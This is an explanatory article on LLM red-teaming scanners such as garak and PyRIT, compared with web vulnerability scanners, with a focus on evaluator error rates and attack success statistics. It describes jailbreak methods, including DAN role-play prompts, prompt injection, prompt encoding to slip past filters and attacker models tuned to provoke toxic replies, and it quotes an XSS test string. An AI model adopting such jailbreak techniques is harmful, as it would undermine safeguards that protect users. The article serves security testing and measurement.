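# Lessons from web vulnerability scanners for LLM red-teaming tools

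## How web scanners and LLM scanners work

A vulnerability scanner is a program that attacks a computer system with the owner's permission and lists the weaknesses it finds. Companies have used these scanners for more than twenty years on their web applications (sites such as shops and banks that take input from a browser and return a page). *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) noted that several industry standards required them, most notably the one for payment cards. Newer scanners test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. They send a model prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as leaking confidential data or writing malware, and decide automatically whether each attempt worked. Security specialists call this kind of authorised attack red teaming.

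Researchers have documented in some detail how web scanners miss flaws, raise false alarms and get benchmark scores that overstate their performance. How much of this applies to LLM scanners depends first on how similarly the two kinds of tool work. The similarity is partly deliberate. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled their LLM scanner, *garak*, on Nmap, a program dating from the 1990s that sends packets to a computer network and analyses the responses.

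### Web scanners

A web scanner, or dynamic application security testing (DAST) tool, attacks a running application through the same pages and forms that visitors use, without needing access to the source code. Doupé and his co-authors divide such a tool into a crawler, an attack module and a module that analyses responses. To test scanners, they built WackoPicko, a photo-sharing site with sixteen deliberate flaws. One of those flaws is simple enough to follow from form field to report.

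Every WackoPicko page has a search box. A visitor who searches for "sunset" gets a page that repeats the term and shows the pictures with that tag. The application copies the term into the page without neutralising the characters that have a special meaning in HTML. If an attacker persuades somebody to open a link with JavaScript in place of the search term, the victim's browser will run that code as if it were the site's own. This is called reflected cross-site scripting (XSS) because the server sends the code straight back in its response. In stored XSS, the server keeps the code, for instance in a guestbook comment, and serves it to later visitors.

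The crawler starts at the site's address, fetches the home page, follows the links, and lists every point at which the application accepts input, including the search form and its one parameter, `query`. For each input, the attack module generates values to test for each type of flaw that the scanner covers. For XSS it might put `<script>alert('xss')</script>` into the parameter; for SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, it would try a stray quotation mark. The analysis module then searches the returned page for the script. If the application had escaped the angle brackets, replacing them with codes that a browser displays as text, the scanner would record nothing. WackoPicko returns the script unchanged, so the scanner reports the type of flaw, the address of the search page, the name of the parameter and the value that triggered the flaw. A developer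 can open that address, see the alert box, add the missing escaping and run the test again.

Some flaws are less obvious, and the scanner has to infer them from symptoms. When a returned page contains a database error, for example, the analysis module reports that SQL injection is possible, which is a reasonable guess but not proof.

The crawler matters because, as Doupé and colleagues point out, a scanner will certainly miss a flaw that its crawler never reaches, whereas a weak attack module only might miss it. WackoPicko has a second stored XSS flaw in its picture comments, and to trigger it a scanner must log in, write a comment, and then confirm a preview of that comment. The site also has a calendar in which each day links to the next, so a crawler that simply follows links will never finish.

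### Static analysers and interactive tools

A static analyser (SAST, for static application security testing) examines source code without running the application. It maps how values move between variables and functions. It also comes with lists of sources, where outside input enters the program; sinks, where a bad value could do damage, such as a database query or a line that prints HTML; and sanitisers, the functions that make input safe. The analyser reports any path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a sanitiser. For a search page like WackoPicko's, it would report the path from the variable that holds the search term to the statement that prints it, with the file and line number. This method covers code that no crawler reaches, but it is approximate. The analyser often cannot determine whether a path could occur in practice or whether a custom sanitiser works, so it reports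 some vulnerabilities that don't exist and misses some that do.

Interactive application security testing (IAST) monitors a program from the inside while it runs. An agent loaded with the application marks incoming data as untrusted and tracks it as the program copies, joins and prints text. If marked data reaches a page or a database query without being cleaned, the agent records the request, as evidence of a real attack, and the line of code responsible. The agent records only code that runs, so human testers, an automated test suite or a web scanner must still exercise the application. The agent must also support the application's programming language and framework.

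### One test through an LLM scanner

A harmless check from garak shows the steps an LLM scanner follows. Programmers often ask models for code, and models sometimes write programs that load software packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names in a public repository, fill the package with malware, and wait for someone to install it.

Suppose a probe, the set of attack prompts aimed at one kind of failure, contains ten requests for short Python programs. One is for a program that calculates the phase of the moon on a given date. The scanner sends this prompt to the target model, which returns a program whose first line loads a package called `easy_moonphase`. The evaluator, the part of the scanner that labels responses, extracts the package name and looks it up in PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. PyPI has no such package, so the evaluator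 labels the response 1, for a successful attack. A program that loaded only real packages would get a 0.

Models vary their answers, and garak requests five responses to each prompt by default, according to the project's page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Ten prompts therefore yield fifty responses. If four of the fifty contain invented packages, the attack success rate (ASR) is 4/50, or 8 per cent. garak's own display turns the count round and would show 46/50, the number of responses that seemed to be in order, next to the failure rate. (The vocabulary differs too. garak's "detectors" do the labelling, and its "evaluators" turn the labels into scores; here "evaluator" always means the part that labels.)

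Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the rate as a formula:

ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is one of N attack prompts, M(xᵢ) is the target model's response to it, and E is the evaluator, which returns 1 or 0 for each pair of prompt and response. The name of the quantity includes E as a reminder that an ASR depends on the evaluator as well as the model. A different evaluator can produce a different rate from the same responses.

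Even the package check, which is about as objective as an evaluator can be, can miss an invented package name. Once an attacker registers the name, the package exists, and a simple look-up in the live repository will pass it.

### Where the prompts and the labels come from

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes the test suite of every scanner it examines as a collection of attacker–evaluator pairs. The attacker and the evaluator can each be fixed or use an LLM.

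Fixed attacks come from a stored list of prompts. An LLM may have written the list beforehand, but no new prompts are added during the scan. A scanner can therefore test two models with identical attacks, and the scan costs little, but the prompts become less effective as developers fix the particular problems they exploit. In the other approach, an attacker LLM writes prompts during the scan, often using a description of the target, and may adjust each prompt to the target's last reply. An early version in garak used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Derczynski and colleagues trained it further on conversations in which human red teamers had got a model to fail, so that it took the target's reply as input and returned the next provocation. It drew toxic language from all seven models they tried, at rates from 1 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 per cent for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. With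 this approach, two scans rarely consist of the same attacks, so a change in the score is harder to interpret.

The simplest evaluators match text. For the "DAN" attacks, which instruct a model to play a character that can "do anything now", garak's detectors searched responses for strings such as "DAN" or "successfully jailbroken", so a refusal that repeated the word "DAN" counted as a successful attack. Trained classifiers are more elaborate. In the GPT-2 experiment, a small language model scored each response for toxicity, and any score above 0.5 counted as a hit. Text matching nonetheless remained the norm in garak for a long time. Erez and colleagues classified 82 per cent of the built-in evaluators in version 0.13.2 as rule-based.

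An LLM judge is a second model that receives the prompt, the response and usually a written standard, and returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. It can recognise a refusal whose wording is not on any list. It also costs more to run, and its verdict depends on the wording of the standard and the model used as the judge. Both kinds of evaluator mislabel responses often enough to affect the results.

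### Five tools

garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit) is a free command-line tool that NVIDIA, the chipmaker, maintains. Version 0.18.0, current in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, and NVIDIA describes them as a mixture of static, dynamic and adaptive. Brokman and colleagues had found a mainly static tool with just over twenty attacker–evaluator pairs when they examined a 2024 version, so older test results do not necessarily describe the present one.

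PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team and reached version 1.2.1 by December 2026. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page lists a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for human testers and a Python framework for building custom attacks. According to Brokman and colleagues, an evaluator LLM judges every reply in PyRIT's multi-turn attacks and decides whether the conversation should continue.

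Giskard is an open-source library from a company of the same name. Giskard's *History, Vision & Values* dates the company to 2021. The user describes an application in plain language, for example as a customer support chatbot for an online shop, and the scanner generates attacks to fit that description. Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* presents this scanner, part of version 3, as the successor to the LLM scan in version 2. The current release in late November 2026 was 3.0.1.

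Promptfoo tests LLM applications for quality as well as security. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company behind it in 2024, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the company. According to its own page, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and is still open source under the MIT licence. At the start of June, the newest release listed on the package index ecosyste.ms was 0.121.13, dated 28 May 2026.

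Meta's CyberSecEval is a suite of benchmarks rather than a scanner, though Brokman and colleagues compared it with the scanners. Much of it tests the code that models write. One test gives the model the ten lines before an insecure passage in existing code, and a detector built on static analysis rules checks whether the model reproduces the flaw. CyberSecEval 4, the current version Meta describes, adds a test of whether an AI agent can repair vulnerabilities automatically.

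The tools overlap. For example, Promptfoo can run CyberSecEval's prompt-injection tests, which use hostile text to try to override a model's instructions (Promptfoo, *CyberSecEval Dataset for LLM Security Testing*). Four of the five tools belong to companies that develop their own language models.

### How the parts correspond

The attack modules correspond most closely. Web scanners take their attack values from heuristics or from published collections of XSS and SQL injection strings, much as an LLM scanner takes prompts from a stored list. garak's "buffs", which encode, paraphrase or translate a prompt before sending it, resemble the disguises web scanners use to get a string past a filter. However, a script tag exploits the grammar of HTML, which is fixed and public, while a prompt exploits a model's response to language, which nobody has written down and which may change with the next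 update.

LLM scanners have no exact equivalent of a crawler. A bare model has one input, the prompt, so there are no pages or forms to explore. Instead, the choice of probes determines which of the endless possible inputs the scan will cover. As with crawling, a weakness that no probe touches will go unreported. Testing a complete application is closer to crawling, because what a customer service agent will do can depend on who has logged in, which documents it has retrieved, which tools it can call and what was said five turns earlier. WackoPicko's comment preview poses a similar problem. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* for December 2025 describe a setting for testing an application in different states, which the user has to configure.

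Response analysis corresponds to the evaluator, but this is the weakest part of the comparison. The XSS check looks for a particular string in a place where a browser would run it, and the package check is the same kind of test. For most LLM probes, the evaluator must instead judge something such as whether a reply is harmful, misleading or against policy, and two careful people may disagree.

Some LLM tools also resemble the static and interactive web scanners. Promptfoo's release notes describe a code scanner, added in November 2025, that searches an application's source code for AI security problems. They also describe tests that use an application's internal traces (records of its steps and errors), which are the closest to IAST.

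### Counting right and wrong reports

The same four terms describe the results of both kinds of scanner. A true positive is a finding that is real, and a false positive is one that is not. A false negative is a real flaw or successful attack that the tool failed to report, and a true negative is a harmless case that it correctly did not report. The table gives invented counts for an LLM scanner that labelled 200 responses.

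| | Attack really worked | Attack really failed |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner reported success | 40 true positives | 20 false positives |
| Scanner reported failure | 10 false negatives | 130 true negatives |

Precision is the share of findings that are real, here 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of real successes that the scanner found, here 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The scanner would report an ASR of 60/200, or 30 per cent, although the attacks really worked in 25 per cent of cases. That 25 per cent is the base rate, and precision depends heavily on it. Readers cannot work out precision or recall from the ASR alone. If the scanner had found 30 of the 50 real successes instead of 40, with the same 20 false positives, the reported ASR would match the real rate of 25 per cent even though 40 labels would be wrong.

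Anyone with time to check the 60 findings can work out the precision. Recall is harder to measure because it requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what was there to find. Web security researchers get it by planting flaws in test applications such as WackoPicko. Brokman and colleagues got a version of it for LLM scanners by labelling over a thousand responses by hand. These labels show which successes an evaluator overlooked, but only among the attacks that the scanner sent. An evaluator can therefore have perfect recall even if the scanner misses most of a model's weaknesses.

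### What counts as a finding

A finding is a reported vulnerability or successful attack that nobody has checked yet. A web scanner's typical finding identifies a fault in a specific location, such as a search page whose `query` parameter passes script through to the browser. If the finding is correct, the fault can be reproduced every time. A developer can fix it with a line of code and confirm the fix by sending the same request again.

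A typical finding from an LLM scanner is a claim about how the model tends to behave. In the package example, the model invented a name in four responses out of fifty, and on another day it might do so in two or seven. The model has no faulty line of code to fix. The owner can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or put a filter in front of it, but each of these may lower the rate without bringing it to zero, or may raise the rate of another problem. The number of findings is also unclear, since one person could count the four responses as four successful attacks and another could count them as one weakness.

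A model's tendency is a fault only if it conflicts with what the owner wants from the system. Derczynski and colleagues argue that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode." A model that writes violent scenes may be working as intended in a tool for novelists but failing badly in a homework helper. A scanner that sends both tools the same prompts will report the same successful attacks for each.

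The contrast between web scanners and LLM scanners is weaker in some cases. WackoPicko lets a customer apply one discount coupon repeatedly until the price reaches zero, and a scanner can recognise this as a flaw only if someone has specified how coupons are supposed to work. The LLM scanner garak includes web injection probes, which try to make a model produce output that would attack the page displaying it. If the page runs a script that the model wrote, the application has an ordinary XSS flaw, which the developer can locate and fix in the usual way, whatever the model's tendencies are.

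## What error rates imply for scanner results

A scanner's reported attack success rate can be far from the true rate even when its evaluator is right most of the time. The gap depends on how often the evaluator counts failed attacks as successes, how often it misses successful ones, and how often the attacks really work. Simple algebra gives both the reported success rate and the share of findings that are real from these three rates. The same algebra applies to web scanners and LLM scanners.

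### The reported rate and the true rate

Let p be the true success rate (the base rate), s the evaluator's sensitivity (recall), and f its false-positive rate, the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. If f is 30 per cent, the evaluator flags 30 per cent of the failed attacks. When nearly all the attacks fail, these false alarms can easily outnumber the real successes, so more than half of the findings can be false.

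Findings come from both groups. The successful attacks contribute ps, and the failed ones contribute (1 − p)f. Therefore:

reported ASR = ps + (1 − p)f

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 5 per cent of the attacks in a scan of 1,000 attempts really work. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, give s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 as rough figures for the pattern matchers that most red-teaming tools use by default. An evaluator with those rates catches 45 of the 50 real successes and wrongly flags 285 of the 950 failures. The scanner therefore reports 330 successful attacks, an ASR of 33 per cent, but only 14 per cent of them are real.

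If f falls to 0.03 and everything else stays the same, the evaluator still catches 45 real successes but raises only about 29 false alarms. The reported ASR drops to 7 per cent and precision rises to 61 per cent. Perfect sensitivity would help much less, since precision would be only 15 per cent with s = 1 and f still at 0.3. When 19 attacks fail for every one that works, the false-positive rate matters far more than the sensitivity.

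With f = 0.3, the scanner would report an ASR of 30 per cent for a model that resisted every attack and 90 per cent for one that resisted none. This narrower range shrinks the real differences between models. If 5 per cent of attacks succeed against one model and 10 per cent against another, the scanner reports 33 and 36 per cent, and a twofold difference looks like noise. The scanner reports too many successes until the true rate reaches 75 per cent, where false alarms and misses cancel out, and too few above that.

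The evaluator's error rates can also differ between targets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and an evaluator labels 80 per cent of responses correctly for both. The scanner reports 60 per cent for one system and 46 per cent for the other, which implies s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 for the first, and s = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the second. With the same s and f but true rates of 5 per cent, the scanner would report 33 and 19 per cent, and a buyer would probably choose the second system for a safety advantage it does not have. The paper also cites a real case, an earlier study in which the judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

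### What one finding is worth

The ratio s/f is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often the evaluator flags a real success than a failure, and it makes precision easy to work out in terms of odds:

odds that a finding is real = (p / (1 − p)) × (s / f)

In the example, the odds before the evaluator assigns a label are 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3 raises them to 3 to 19, or 3 in 22, which is the same 14 per cent as before. With f = 0.03, the ratio is 30, the odds are 30 to 19, and precision is 61 per cent. At this base rate, a finding is more likely to be real than false only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 19.

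Computer security researchers have known about this problem since at least the 1990s. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of the sick and 99 per cent of the healthy, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A person who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if an alarm system catches every intrusion, it can wrongly flag only about one innocent record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, still saw no clear understanding in the field of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

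LLM scans are less extreme, since attack prompts usually work more often than one time in 50,000. But the base rate falls as developers make their models safer, and precision falls with it. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, if 1 per cent of attacks truly work, only 3 per cent of findings are real.

A second evaluator that checks only the findings of the first can raise precision. If the two err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Noumi and colleagues add a judge with s = 0.85 and f = 0.1 to the pattern matcher, which raises the combined ratio from 3 to 25.5 and precision from 14 to 57 per cent. Recall falls because a real success now has to pass both checks, and only about 38 of the 50 do. If the second evaluator tends to make the same mistakes as the first, the gain in precision shrinks and, in the worst case, disappears. Noumi and colleagues therefore advise against using two differently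 worded prompts to the same model as the two stages.

### Are 0.9 and 0.3 realistic?

The two values in the example were not measured, and Noumi and colleagues describe their operating points as illustrative. They arrived at the calculation after one of their tools flagged refusals as successful jailbreaks. They publish no precision or recall for their own platform because they have no labelled ground truth for its real targets.

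Measurements by Erez and colleagues allow a rough check. In the 22 attack categories they examined most closely, garak's default evaluators, most of them rule-based, agreed with a separate LLM's labels on 72 per cent of responses. An evaluator with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 would be right 71 per cent of the time at a 5 per cent base rate. The match is weak evidence for those values, because many combinations of s, f and p give the same accuracy. An evaluator that never reported anything would be 95 per cent accurate at that base rate. Measured accuracy also ranged from 2 to 100 per cent across categories, so a single f cannot describe a whole garak scan.

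*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) gives enough detail to work out s and f separately, though not for pattern matchers. Gao ran four judges on 596 responses that human annotators had already labelled. One judge is a classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark, and the other three are small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 270 of the responses were harmful, which makes it possible to calculate the false-positive rates. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas to a scan in which 5 per cent of attacks work.

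| Judge | s | f | s/f | Precision on the labelled set | Precision at p = 5% | Reported ASR at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 0.16 | 6 | 84% | 24% | 20% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 0.13 | 5 | 81% | 21% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.009 | 19 | 94% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 0.006 | 10 | 89% | 34% | 0.9% |

None of the four judges has an f as high as 0.3, so that value looks pessimistic for model-based judges, though it remains a guess for pattern matchers. Precision at a 5 per cent base rate is still poor for all four, and the rates they would report for that same true rate range from 0.9 to 20 per cent. The two Qwen values of f are based on only three and two false alarms, so they could be quite inaccurate. Gao also did not tune the judges' prompts, and better wording might raise the low sensitivities.

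Precision falls from the fifth column to the sixth entirely because of the base rate. About 45 per cent of Gao's responses were harmful, against 5 per cent in the imagined scan. The scores in garak's documentation also depend on the base rate. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, the project tests detectors on labelled responses and ranks them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Any score above 0.8 is rated "Excellent", the top grade. If half the responses were real successes, the evaluator with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 would have an F1 of 0.82 and be rated "Excellent". At a 5 per cent base rate, its F1 would be 0.24, which is "Poor" on garak's scale.

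Errors also arise when an evaluator cannot label a response at all, for example because the model's provider blocked the reply or the connection failed. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT recorded such cases as failed attacks. Suppose 30 per cent of real successes and 10 per cent of failures cannot be scored. Then s drops from 0.9 to 0.63 and f only from 0.3 to 0.27, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2.3. The scanner now misses more than a third of the real successes, and Noumi and colleagues expect these to include the most severe ones. According to garak's current documentation, *Reporting*, the tool counts responses it cannot score separately and leaves them out of the total used to calculate the rate.

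### The Youden index

Another way to combine the two rates is the Youden index, J = s − f, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect evaluator scores 1. An evaluator that flags successes and failures equally often, such as one that flags everything, scores 0. The OWASP Benchmark, a test suite for web security tools, uses this difference as its score.

The base rate p does not appear in J, so a tester can change the mix of flawed and harmless cases without changing the score. This makes J useful for comparing tools, but a user cannot work out from J alone what share of findings will be real. The evaluator with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 has a J of 0.6 in every scan, yet 75 per cent of its findings are real when half the attacks work and only 14 per cent are when 5 per cent work.

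Evaluators with the same J can also behave very differently at the same base rate. One with s = 0.63 and f = 0.03 has a J of 0.6 too, but its likelihood ratio is 21, and at a 5 per cent base rate 53 per cent of its findings are real. It misses 37 per cent of real successes, where the other misses 10 per cent. A team with little time for checking might prefer it anyway. (The discrimination rate, which the US standards institute NIST has used for static analysers, leaves out the base rate as well, since it compares each flawed case with one fixed version.)

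Among Gao's judges, the HarmBench classifier has a J of 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B only 0.16, but at a 5 per cent base rate a single finding from Qwen2.5-7B is about twice as likely to be real as one from the HarmBench classifier. J matters more for estimating the overall rate than for assessing a single finding.

### Correcting the reported rate

If s and f are known, the first formula can be solved for the true rate:

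p = (reported ASR − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.9 − 0.3) recovers the true 5 per cent. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, with s and f estimated from a human-labelled calibration set. The method requires s to be greater than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If they are equal, the evaluator's labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

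The corrected rate is very sensitive to f when few attacks work. If the evaluator's real false-positive rate is 0.3 but the team believes it is 0.25, the corrected rate becomes 0.08/0.65, or about 12 per cent, more than twice the true value. If the team believes it is 0.33, the corrected rate is zero, and at 0.35 it is negative. Each percentage point of error in f moves the estimate by roughly 1.6 points. Even if s were known exactly, the team would have to label about 20,000 failed attacks by hand to estimate p to within one point with 95 per cent confidence. It would do better to label the 1,000 responses in the scan, which would give the answer directly. With f = 0.03, the same accuracy would take about 1,300 labelled failed attacks.

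The correction divides by the Youden index, J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that when J is small, the estimate becomes unstable and its confidence interval can widen sharply. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has a J of 0.16, an error of one point in f would shift the estimate by nearly six points.

The correction is practical when the judge is good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1 per cent and its false-positive rate was 3.2 per cent. At these rates, the formula reduces a raw rate of 5 per cent to about 2 per cent but leaves a raw rate of 20 per cent almost unchanged, because false alarms and misses balance at that level. The study's own corrections were also largest where the raw rates were low.

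Gao proposes multiplying the reported attack success rate by the evaluator's precision when the evaluator flags too much. This removes the false positives only if the precision comes from data with the same base rate as the scan. When the true rate is 5 per cent and the HarmBench classifier reports 20 per cent, multiplying by the precision of 0.835 from Gao's labelled set gives 17 per cent. Measuring precision on a sample of the same data, as Gao recommends, would solve this problem, but the corrected rate would still leave out the successes that the evaluator missed.

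A reported rate of zero can limit the true rate only if the judge's sensitivity, s, is known. If a judge with s = 0.2 flags nothing in 1,000 independent attempts, the true rate is unlikely to be above 1.5 per cent. If nobody has measured s for the kind of failure in question, the judge might miss every case, so a zero puts no limit on the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges for AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a zero from any judge with low sensitivity puts no limit on the true rate, which is too strong when the sensitivity is known.

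Confidence intervals may not account for detector error. The intervals in garak's reports reflect a detector's sensitivity and specificity (1 − f) when those figures are available; otherwise, according to the documentation, "a perfect detector is assumed." In the first example, an interval that covered only sampling error would run from about 30 to 36 per cent, although the true rate is 5 per cent. Sampling error can also be large. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) criticises safety tests for using too few prompts to compare systems. By the standard method it describes, five successes in 100 prompts are consistent with any true rate from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent, even with a perfect evaluator.

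### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose prompt fails can send it again. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. For this reason, garak's reports now include hit@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. According to garak's documentation, a jailbreak that works on one reply in five is a working jailbreak, although the ordinary attack success rate (ASR) of 20 per cent makes it look mild.

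The success rate per response is easy to confuse with the share of prompts that succeed at least once over many responses. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent. The first score counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second was based on one response per prompt. A prompt with a 1 per cent chance of success per response would have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The researchers also sent 160 prompts without a jailbreak to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly variable. They counted at least one success for 83 per cent of the prompts. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for its best jailbreak on that model, though with a different judge.

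Repeated attempts also give the evaluator more chances to be wrong. With f = 0.03, it raises at least one false alarm in 95 per cent of runs of 100 failed attacks. If the attack works 2 per cent of the time and s = 0.9, the scanner reports at least one success in 99 per cent of runs. A report of "at least one success in 100" therefore hardly distinguishes a weak model from one that always refuses. The problem already appears at garak's default of five responses per prompt, where a model that always refuses would get a hit@5 of 14 per cent from an evaluator with f = 0.03, and of 83 per cent with f = 0.3. Somebody has to read the flagged responses, but with the lower f there are only three to five per hundred attempts.

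All these figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice this often fails:

- A model at temperature 0, the setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers, gives nearly the same reply each time, so 100 repeats may amount to a single test.
- Prompts differ. If half of them work 4 per cent of the time and the other half never, the average is still 2 per cent, but the chance that a randomly chosen prompt succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is 49 per cent instead of 87.
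- Evaluator errors repeat. A text matcher that misreads a model's standard refusal will misread it every time. If the overall f of 0.03 comes from 3 per cent of prompts that always cause a false alarm, then only 3 per cent of prompts will show one, however many times the scanner repeats them.
- An attacker LLM that adapts each prompt to the last reply makes every attempt depend on the one before.

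Experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the variation between prompts matters. About 20 per cent of single attempts succeeded across most settings of a Llama 2 model. At more random settings, fewer prompts had practically no chance of success, and a larger share of prompts succeeded at least once in 49 attempts, although the average attack was no more effective.

### Reproducing a finding

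For an ordinary web flaw such as the one in WackoPicko's search box, the probability p that a given attack succeeds is either 0 or 1, so repeating the attack a hundred times reveals nothing new. False alarms also tend to repeat, but a single manual check is enough to expose one. Base rates still determine how many of a web scanner's findings are false, but each finding takes less effort to check than one from an LLM red-teaming tool.

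Some flaws, however, need repeated tests. Some scanners detect SQL injection by sending a command that makes the database pause and then timing the response, but a slow network can produce the same delay. Other flaws appear only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment.

Failing to reproduce a finding on an LLM proves little. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time, a developer who tries it ten more times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, and could easily dismiss a real weakness as a false alarm. The developer would need 149 independent attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work again. Testing a fix takes just as many attempts, because ten refusals in a row would be the most likely result whether or not the fix had any effect.

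## Tests of web scanners on sites with planted vulnerabilities

Between 2007 and 2018, several researchers ran web scanners on applications with known flaws and counted how many the scanners missed. The scanners typically missed about half, and often more.

### Suto's tests on vendors' demonstration sites

Larry Suto, an application security consultant, published the first of two comparisons in October 2007. He gave three commercial scanners (AppScan, WebInspect and NTOSpider) the addresses of three applications and ran them without further help, a method known as "point and shoot". NTOSpider, the least known of the three, did best on every measure. CGISecurity's *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Coverage of Web Application Security Scanners*, a blog post with long extracts from the study, reports that AppScan missed 88 per cent and WebInspect 95 per cent of the genuine flaws that NTOSpider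 found. These percentages leave out any flaw that NTOSpider missed.

Suto also measured coverage with Fortify Tracer, a tool that records which security-critical functions in an application run during a test. This method doesn't require a list of known flaws. A Black Hat conference paper, *Countering The Faults Of Web Scanners*, used the same tool on open-source applications and found that automated and manual attacks reached an average of only 25 per cent of the security-related functions.

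Many security professionals objected to Suto's 2007 study because he had not trained the scanners by walking them through the applications first. His second study, which the technology site SemiAccurate reprinted in 2010, was partly a response to them. According to SemiAccurate's *Web Security Scanners Evaluated*, Suto ran seven products on the demonstration sites that scanner vendors fill with deliberate flaws to show off their tools. He expected each product to do best on its own vendor's site and wanted to see which would most often come second.

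Suto ran each product first with default settings and then again after training. For the trained scans, he directed the tool to every page, trained it to fill in the forms, and took advice from vendors and experienced users. The exception was Qualys, a managed service from which he only ordered scans. The work took about 120 hours and covered more than 100 flaws.

Suto's headline figure was that the tools missed 49 per cent of the flaws "even when fully trained". Dark Reading's *Test*, a news report on the study, lists detection rates for all seven products, and these give an average miss rate of 49 per cent only if Qualys, which Suto did not train, is included. The six trained products missed about 45 per cent on average. NTOSpider lowers that average considerably, since it found 94 per cent of the flaws and no other product found more than 62 per cent.

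Training made less difference than the critics had predicted. NTOSpider's detection rate rose from 92 to 94 per cent and AppScan's stayed at about 55, though Hailstorm's rose from 40 to 62. Some scanners missed many flaws even on their own vendors' sites. SemiAccurate reports that HP's WebInspect missed 55 per cent of the flaws on HP's demonstration site before training and 42 per cent afterwards. Acunetix missed 37 per cent on its two sites before training and 31 per cent afterwards.

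Jeremiah Grossman, founder of WhiteHat Security, which had declined to take part, told Dark Reading that when scanners miss a flaw, it is almost always because the crawler failed to find the right link. That doesn't easily explain the flaws missed in the trained scans, because Suto had already pointed the tools to the pages. Either the attack and analysis modules also failed, or the training was less thorough than Suto believed.

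### The vendors' replies

Acunetix had evidence that the training was incomplete. Suto's stated method was to give every scanner a username and password wherever a site required them, but Acunetix replied that its scanner had not received them in either mode. Suto had recorded that the scanner missed four XSS flaws on `userinfo.php`, a page only logged-in users can open. Acunetix found them when it repeated the scan with a login. It also found several flaws on a rival's site that Suto had recorded as misses, probably because that scan had also lacked a login.

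This objection holds because it names particular pages and anyone with a copy of the scanner could check it. Acunetix's overall score of 47 per cent is therefore too low, although nobody has worked out by how much, and the 31 per cent miss rate on its own sites is also unreliable.

Acunetix also found in its server logs that a copy of NTOSpider had visited its demonstration site on 20 January 2010. The copy was running from a folder whose name included "NTOBJECTIVES/SOURCE", which suggested that the computer had access to the product's source code. Acunetix called this suspicious but conceded that it did not have enough evidence to accuse anyone. The log entry does not show who ran the scan or whether it was related to Suto's test.

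HP disputed the ground truth. Its reply, which CGISecurity's *Larry Suto Web Application Security Scanner Comparison Report Inaccurate Vendors Say* quotes, asserted that some of Suto's flaws were false positives and that WebInspect had found real ones missing from his list. Suto answered in the comments that HP had published no actual findings. He added that some vendors had not wanted him to mention how much expert configuration their products needed, because customers thought of them as easy to use. (The blog's author had worked for WebInspect's original maker and thought that HP and Acunetix both had valid points.)

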